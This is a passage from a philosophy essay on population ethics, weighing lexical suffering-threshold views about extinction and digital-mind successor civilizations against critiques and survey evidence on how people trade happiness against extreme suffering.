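The parallel is closest in the case of replacement by happier AI. Suppose digital minds could produce more welfare than we do with the resources that now support humanity. Total utilitarians should then approve of killing us to make room for them if no gentler option would produce as much welfare. A gentler option would nearly always come close. A civilization that could reach 10<sup>22</sup> stars could leave us the Sun and keep practically everything else. But total utilitarians are supposed to maximise welfare, so they would need to justify even that tiny loss.

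Believers in a threshold could also favour replacement, since a long human future would probably contain more tortured lives than the one-victim civilization.

Knutsson's comparison therefore works against people who accept total utilitarianism but reject a threshold because it could make killing everyone right, since they have the same reason to reject their own theory. His cases count against consequentialism, not the threshold in particular. They don't answer the separate objection that ranking an empty future above one full of flourishing people is absurd.

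### Better outcomes and reasons to preserve humanity

The lexical threshold view only ranks outcomes, so someone can accept it together with a constraint against killing. They then need not accept a duty to end the world, but they must still accept that an empty future would be better. The view also seems to imply that we should be glad if a disaster that nobody caused ended everything.

Mogensen cites Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick for reasons to keep humanity going that don't come from comparing populations. Scheffler argues that much of what we value, such as medical research or a musical tradition, depends on there being people after us. Frick argues that humanity itself is valuable and worth conserving. We often reason this way about smaller things. For example, someone can have a reason to preserve an old language without first working out whether its continued use would increase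 total welfare.

These reasons work only if they do more than add value to the outcome. If humanity's survival were just another good, someone who believes in a threshold would have to say that it could not make up for a tortured life. The reasons also may not support an AI successor, since someone who wants to conserve humanity might see the successor as either its continuation or its end. But once a successor existed, its members could have similar reasons to conserve their own civilization.

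### Setting the threshold out of reach

Believers in a threshold could also avoid the objection by setting the threshold so low on the scale of welfare that perhaps nobody will ever have a life that bad. Mogensen concedes that such versions of the view may be mere theoretical curiosities. With a threshold that low, even a lifetime of torture as bad as any human has suffered might not disqualify a civilization.

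The one-victim civilization might still fail, because its victim suffers at or near the worst level possible. But if digital minds can suffer much more than humans, we have less reason to be confident that nobody will ever reach the threshold. The objection therefore returns for anyone who, like Bergman, gives priority to avoiding even the smallest chance of extreme suffering.

### Reasons for restraint

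Bergman is morally uncertain and wants to cooperate with people who disagree with him. He also thinks irreversible acts need broad agreement among thoughtful people, because otherwise the most confident person decides for everybody. Suppose ending the world would be a mistake, and ten people could each do it. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will.

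These are good reasons not to act on the ranking, and they apply to creating a successor civilization as well as to ending one. Creating a trillion minds may be just as hard to undo as ending a civilization, and the most optimistic developer could decide for everyone. But most of these reasons would not apply to someone who was certain of the theory and had everybody's agreement. Bergman's replies also don't change the ranking itself.

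Bergman adds that nobody can in fact remove all sentient life and prevent it from returning. He admits that this is suspiciously convenient, but it matters a great deal to people who want to minimise extreme suffering. Knutsson lists several ways in which human extinction might increase suffering:

- More wild animals could live and suffer in the space that humans now occupy.
- Nobody would be left to help those animals.
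- Beings that suffer could evolve again on Earth.
- A crueller civilization might settle parts of the universe that ours would otherwise have reached.

He also gives the main opposing consideration, that our descendants might spread suffering far beyond Earth. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Given this reply, people who believe in a threshold can still say that an empty *universe* would be better than ours, but they can't say that human extinction would be better. They may even want a successor that would relieve more extreme suffering elsewhere than it contained.

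### Häyry's revision

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Matti Häyry (2023) tries to keep negative utilitarianism but avoid a duty to end the world. Instead of minimising suffering, he aims to reduce the frustration of two fundamental needs, the need to avoid suffering and the need to direct one's own life. He treats frustrating either need as equally bad, and still gives no weight to positive goods.

To decide whether anybody has a duty, Häyry asks a series of questions about whatever threatens to frustrate a need:

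1. Does it frustrate a fundamental need?
2. Is the individual or group affected autonomous?
3. Do they accept the frustration?
4. If not, can they avoid it themselves, or do they need help?
5. Would helping them frustrate someone else's fundamental needs?

If the answer to the last question is yes, he defers the case and decides it by further considerations, including common sense and proportionality. He admits that his theory therefore departs from standard utilitarianism.

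Häyry thinks it would be rational for all of humanity to choose to die out, but not a moral duty. If humanity wants to continue, he thinks it can collectively accept the suffering involved, so nobody has a duty to end it. He extends some of this protection to animals because they usually try to stay alive, and the same reasoning might protect simple digital minds that also try to stay alive.

The weak point in Häyry's argument is its reliance on collective acceptance. In the one-victim civilization, a trillion minds might agree to continue, but the victim might not, and Häyry doesn't explain why the others may accept torment on the victim's behalf. If we instead treat the victim as an individual who needs help, and the only way to help is to kill the others, the victim's fundamental needs conflict with theirs and Häyry would defer the case. His procedure then blocks any automatic duty to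 end the civilization, but he doesn't rank the options. The procedure blocks that duty by restricting what we may do to others, and someone who believes in a threshold could accept the same restriction without giving up the threshold.

### Crisp's asteroid

Other philosophers accept that extinction might be better and question whether that is so hard to believe. Roger Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, imagines that an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth and that you can deflect it. Extinction would be bad for many individuals but good for some, such as people dying in agony that drugs can't relieve. To compare these interests, Crisp borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which you judge an outcome by imagining that you will live through every experience in it. Crisp would not readily accept an offer from God to experience all the pleasures and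 pains that will occur if the asteroid misses.

Crisp then considers one hour of torture by electric shock, and thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could counterbalance it. If that belief is correct, the best outcome would be for the asteroid to hit. He stresses that he is claiming only that extinction might be good, and that we should think about the question much more.

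Crisp's longer paper, *Pessimism about the Future*, extends the claim to goods other than pleasure, such as achievement, friendship, knowledge and art. He argues that pessimism, the view that the asteroid's impact would be good overall, is at least as reasonable as optimism or agnosticism. This does not rule out optimism. He allows that there may be good arguments that an experience could be so wonderful that it outweighs any amount of suffering, but he finds this less plausible. If all three attitudes are reasonable, the value of the future alone cannot settle what to do about the asteroid.

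The asteroid case also exposes a gap in the reply that a ranking is not a duty. Letting the asteroid hit isn't killing, at least as most people understand it, so a constraint against killing doesn't require you to deflect it. Believers in a threshold who think you must deflect it need a further duty, such as a duty to rescue people when you easily can. Crisp thinks a believer in such duties could still reasonably decide that preventing the worst suffering matters more. But most people would find it much more obvious that billions of people who want to live have a claim to be rescued than that preventing this suffering matters more.

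### Not creating a civilization and ending one

Crisp suspects that our reluctance to let the asteroid hit is partly status quo bias. In *Pessimism about the Future*, he therefore describes a case called "Something or Nothing", in which you can prevent a world from existing. It would contain many billions of lives of excruciating suffering and many billions of very good ones. He suggests that if you hesitate to let this world come into existence, you should be more willing to let the asteroid destroy ours.

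This is a useful test of how we rank outcomes, and the comparison is the same as between a successor civilization with victims and no successor. But there may be a reason other than bias to treat the two choices differently. Nobody loses anything if a world is never created, while the people on Earth would lose their lives and everything they were trying to do.

The lexical threshold view also applies differently to the two choices. Mogensen's definition compares adding lives with not adding them, but killing people shortens their lives without removing them from the population. In the next table, G stands for the flourishing lives at full length, g for the same lives cut short, and *t* for one tortured life.

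| When the choice arises | Without the civilization, or if it ends | If it begins or continues | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the civilization exists | Nobody | G + *t* | Not creating it |
| Before the victim exists | g | G + *t* | Ending it |
| After the victim has died | g + *t* | G + *t* | Letting it continue |

The first verdict, that an empty world is better than G + *t*, is the threshold view itself. The second, that g is better than G + *t*, follows by transitivity if we add the premise that the shortened lives are at least as good as an empty world. In the third case, both options include the tortured life, so by separability only the length of the flourishing lives matters. Even a firm believer in the threshold therefore has no reason to end a civilization because of victims it had in the past.

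If the victim is still suffering, the answer depends on which version of the view one holds. Vinding counts moments of unbearable suffering, so he has to rank a painless end above more torment. Mogensen's definition leaves that ranking open if the victim's life has already passed the threshold.

The second row is the disturbing one because a real civilization would nearly always have more victims ahead of it. A constraint against killing forbids acting on that row, but no comparable constraint rules out choosing not to create the civilization. Knutsson makes the same distinction. He thinks it is fine to argue that humans should stop having children, or should not spend resources on ensuring their survival as a species, but that nobody should advocate or engage in violence.

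Not creating people is still a serious recommendation, because the same reasoning applies to human children. Häyry thinks that would-be parents have a strong initial duty not to reproduce, since a child will suffer without having agreed to exist, but he defers the final judgment because the parents' autonomy is also at stake. Parfit argued that we may have children even if their lives would be bleak, because they might choose to bear the burden for the sake of a good future. Knutsson replies that many children die terribly before they can form any view about this, and that some adults would never consent. Mogensen also notes, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, that Parfit's belief that our descendants *might* make the future very good is much weaker than a belief that they will.

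Someone who opposes creating a successor because it would probably contain a victim of extreme suffering has to explain why humanity may continue, since a human future carries that risk too. People's wish to have children and their reasons to conserve what they value might justify taking that risk. Those reasons apply less clearly to a civilization of new minds, especially if nobody now alive needs it.

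## How far our reactions can be trusted

Bergman would refuse decades of torture no matter what bliss followed, while one of his readers would accept the trade without hesitation. Mogensen and Mayerfeld react differently to victims whose suffering benefits nobody. Much of the case for or against a threshold depends on such reactions, so it matters how common they are and where they come from.

### How much happiness people ask for

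*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, 474 Americans considered a world of 1,000 people. Some were always as happy as someone falling in love, and the rest were always as unhappy as someone under torture. About half the participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world. Their average answer was 76 per cent, or roughly three happy people for each tormented one. The others answered a similar question about happy and unhappy time within each life, and averaged 75 per cent.

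By that standard, the one-victim civilization is easily good enough. But an average is weak evidence of how many people believe in a threshold. Someone who thinks nothing makes up for torture should answer 100 per cent, and the article doesn't report how many participants did. If one in ten had, the others would have averaged about 73 per cent. In a world of 1,000 people, the most lopsided mixture is 999 happy people to one victim, so someone who wanted a million happy people for each victim would also have had to answer 100 per cent.

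The second experiment, with 356 people, used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. Very mild unhappiness was at −1 and very mild happiness at +1. The last column of the table shows how a total utilitarian would answer if "mildly" means 1 and "extremely" means 100.

| People in the world | Average share that had to be happy | Total utilitarian's answer |
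|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy and extremely unhappy | 72% | Just over 50% |
| Mildly happy and extremely unhappy | 82% | Just over 99% |
| Mildly happy and mildly unhappy | 65% | Just over 50% |
| Extremely happy and mildly unhappy | 62% | About 1% |

Participants wanted more happy people when the suffering was extreme, but their answers varied far less than the intensity of the happiness and suffering did. In the second row, they required far fewer happy people than a total utilitarian would. On average, they would accept a world where nearly one person in five suffers as badly as possible and everyone else feels slightly better than neutral. They seem to have paid more attention to whether people were happy or unhappy than to how happy or unhappy they were.

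People might ask for extra happiness because they give suffering more weight, or only because they imagine it as more intense. To separate these explanations, the researchers told 278 people that the happiness and suffering were both mild and exactly equal in intensity. On average, participants still said that about 62 per cent of a population would have to be happy. But the most common answer was 51, and 37 per cent of participants answered 50 or 51, much as a total utilitarian would. In the previous experiment, only about 20 per cent gave either of those answers for mild happiness and suffering.

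Asked a different question, 157 people thought, on average, that adding one extremely happy person to a world was about as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad. MacAskill emphasises this symmetry, while *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* emphasises the asymmetry in the earlier results.

In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Reinstein summarises two expert reviews of the experiments. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, suspects that the wording created the asymmetry. People may want a clear majority of happy people before they call a world positive, and a clear majority of unhappy people before they call one negative. Their answers would then reflect caution about either verdict rather than special concern about suffering. The other reviewer, who is anonymous, points out that an average of many moral positions may be one that nobody holds, and doubts that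 participants could do the necessary arithmetic. In a later experiment, where two populations had equal totals, only 35 per cent of participants worked out the totals correctly for happy populations and 26 per cent for unhappy ones.

A stronger reason for caution is that participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first 1,000. The extra people raise the average, but their lives are close to the worst imaginable. When asked about such additions in general terms, participants said they were bad. One victim in a trillion barely changes a civilization's average, so people who judge by the average might approve of the one-victim civilization without weighing the victim's suffering at all.

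### People who refuse any price

In some smaller studies, people did refuse outright to trade pain for pleasure. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study from 2001 in which Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it. Of those asked how many people would have to benefit, all but one said no number was large enough. In another version, where a single person received all the pleasure, participants did name an amount they would accept, but the lowest was 800 minutes of pleasure for one minute of pain.

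In a pilot study, Caviola's team also asked 172 people about a button that would create a new world containing 10 people who generally suffer. Participants said how many generally happy people the world would also need before they would press it (question quoted in Contestabile, 2022, *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*). The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each one who suffers. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* suggests that people might be equally demanding about settling space, but calls for studies that ask them directly. The one-victim civilization has ten billion times as many happy minds as even a 100-to-1 ratio requires.

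Contestabile considers two explanations for the jump from 3 to 100. Pressing a button makes people responsible for the suffering, so they may be following a rule against causing harm, as Mogensen thinks readers of Omelas do. Or responsibility may make them imagine the victims more vividly. Contestabile doubts the first explanation, because someone strictly following such a rule would not press the button for any number. But many people treat such rules as strong but not absolute, so a finite answer doesn't rule out the first explanation.

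Tomasik's 2015 survey asked 99 people about a trade within one life, and almost half refused it for any number of extra years. In the wording given in Reducing Suffering's *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare*, a genie offers extra years of happy, youthful and interesting life to anyone who first agrees to burn in gasoline for one minute. The highest finite option covered 15 years to a trillion trillion trillion years. Tomasik notes that people may have refused for reasons other than the minute of pain, such as distrusting the genie, expecting to stay burned, or not wanting to live that long. Reinstein searched for follow-ups to the work by Caviola's team and found none, so the evidence about outright refusal still comes from small samples.

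### Numbers nobody can picture

People who say that no amount of happiness is enough may mean only that they can't picture an amount that would be. The philosopher John Broome thinks we shouldn't trust anyone's intuitions about tens of billions of people. He compares them to judging a bridge by eye, which worked for log bridges, but engineers needed a theory to build long spans of steel and concrete.

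Many people misjudge large numbers. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* describes experiments from 2013 in which David Landy and colleagues asked people to place numbers on a line. About half did well, but about 35 per cent made a systematic error, typically placing a million about halfway between a thousand and a billion, when it belongs about a thousandth of the way along. The difficulty may begin only with very large numbers. In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, people placed numbers up to 100 million as accurately as small ones, perhaps because they mentally crossed out the zeros.

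The error may also affect happiness more than suffering. In one experiment by Caviola and colleagues, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but not ten billion to one billion. When the people were unhappy, participants' preference for the smaller population grew stronger as the numbers rose. If people stop counting extra happiness but keep counting extra suffering, they will easily conclude that no amount of happiness is enough. However, some participants' comments suggest they were worried about overcrowding.

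Theron Pummer replies to this kind of scepticism in *Intuitions about large number cases*. He argues that the intuition that no number of mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, is worse than two years of torture for one person has decent support that doesn't depend on picturing large numbers. Someone might think, for example, that a hangnail never gives anybody the kind of complaint that torture does, and that the same is true of every further hangnail. They need to understand "every" to think this, but they don't need to imagine a trillion of anything. The sequence argument is a better challenge to that thought than any experiment with number lines.

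Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also finds the case for distrusting our judgments about large numbers unconvincing. His own torture premise is such a judgment, but his opponents need them too, since anyone who finds it obvious that a trillion flourishing minds make up for one victim can't picture a trillion either.

One remedy is to restate large numbers on a smaller scale. In a study described by Carnegie Mellon University, 392 people compared relief packages of $100 billion and $2 trillion, and told them apart better when they saw the cost per person. One suffering mind in a trillion is the same proportion as one second in about 32,000 years. That comparison makes the victim seem negligible, but people who believe in a threshold deny that the proportion is what matters.

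### Pain as an alarm

An injury can kill an animal in seconds, while a single meal or mating rarely improves its prospects as much. Caviola and colleagues suggest that natural selection may therefore have made humans care more about avoiding suffering than about gaining happiness. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik reports a similar explanation by the researcher Carl Shulman.

Evolution may have made the worst human pain more intense than the best human pleasure. Our reluctance to accept such pain for the sake of such pleasure would then reflect a real difference in humans, but it would be a poor guide to digital minds, whose designers might give them pleasures as intense as any agony. Or evolution may have led us to give pain more weight than its intensity deserves, making our reluctance partly a bias. The experiments suggest a mixture of both, because asking participants to assume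 equal intensity moved their answers closer to 50 per cent, but not all the way.

Explaining a reaction doesn't show that it is mistaken. Natural selection also explains why we enjoy food and company, and few people conclude that these pleasures are worthless. And not everyone who gives suffering priority thinks it is more intense than happiness. Reducing Suffering gives Tomasik's view that happiness and suffering are incomparable by nature and that preventing extreme suffering comes first morally. He would hold this view even if some minds could feel bliss as intense as extreme suffering.

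However, the evolutionary explanation fits a strong but limited aversion to agony better than an unlimited one. An animal that never risked serious injury for food or a mate would leave few offspring. But once an injury is happening, pain protects an animal best if it overrides every other concern. Someone whose hand is in a fire needs to pull it out before considering anything else. If agony evolved to work this way, people in agony would feel that nothing could be worth enduring it, whether or not they were right.

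### Judging agony from outside and inside

Few people who answer these surveys have felt anything close to the worst pain or the greatest joy. Experience seems to affect such choices. Adler, Dolan and colleagues asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between happier and healthier lives. Happier people were more likely to choose the happier lives, and healthier people the healthier ones. But Caviola and colleagues found no link between how happy participants were and how much happiness they asked for. Contestabile suspects that comfortable Americans underestimate how badly distant people suffer. They may also underestimate joys they have never felt.

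Some people have experienced extreme suffering. Cluster headaches are attacks of severe pain around one eye that can return every day for weeks. The top category on one pain scale is for pain that many people would choose to die to escape, and it includes cluster headaches as an example. Akathisia, which some psychiatric drugs can cause, is agitation and a need to move that can become unbearable, and some people have killed themselves during it.

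This is strong evidence that suffering can be bad enough that people will give up the rest of their lives to end it. But the life they give up is limited, and they may expect it to contain more of the same pain, so their choice doesn't show that they would also turn down a billion years of bliss. Many others with these conditions choose to go on living, but that doesn't prove happiness makes up for their pain, since they may fear death or be staying alive for their families.

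Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* raises, as an open research question, whether any amount of good life would persuade past torture victims to go through the torture again. Their answers would be better informed than most people's but would depend on memory.

Tomasik and Vinding give special authority to what people judge while they are in extreme pain. Such pain makes it hard to appreciate happiness, and it can also distort people's choices in ways that Tomasik and Vinding would have to recognise. Under torture, people may betray a friend to the same treatment to stop their own pain, which doesn't reduce extreme suffering at all. Tomasik and Vinding could reply that they trust victims only about whether happiness can make up for such pain, not about who should suffer it. But judging that requires comparing happiness with pain, and agony seems to make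 people worse at the comparison even though they know more about the pain.

### What better evidence could settle

Larger surveys in more countries could establish which trades people say they would accept and how many people would refuse them all. Interviews with survivors could show which experiences are worst and correct the impressions of those of us who have only imagined them. Experiments that help people grasp large numbers could show that some refusals are mistakes. If people who refuse "any amount" of happiness accept a particular amount once they understand it better, they weren't giving the suffering lexical priority.

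No experiment could confirm that suffering has lexical priority over happiness, meaning that no amount of happiness could outweigh it, because researchers can offer only particular amounts. Someone who refuses a trillion years of bliss and then a trillion trillion behaves exactly like someone who would accept slightly more than the last offer. Asking whether any amount would be enough reveals whether they believe in lexical priority, not whether they are right. An acceptance is more informative because it shows that the person doesn't give that suffering lexical priority. Those who think lexical priority begins at some threshold of suffering can still say that the person chose badly or that the threshold is higher.

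What people would choose for themselves also doesn't settle what makes a civilization better. Total utilitarians could say that everyone gives pain too much weight, even if everyone would refuse to be tortured for any reward. And if everyone would accept torture for some reward, Vinding could still ask how happiness in a trillion other minds makes up for the suffering of a victim who receives none of it. The two sides could therefore agree about how every experience feels and what everyone would choose, but disagree about whether the one-victim civilization is better than nothing.
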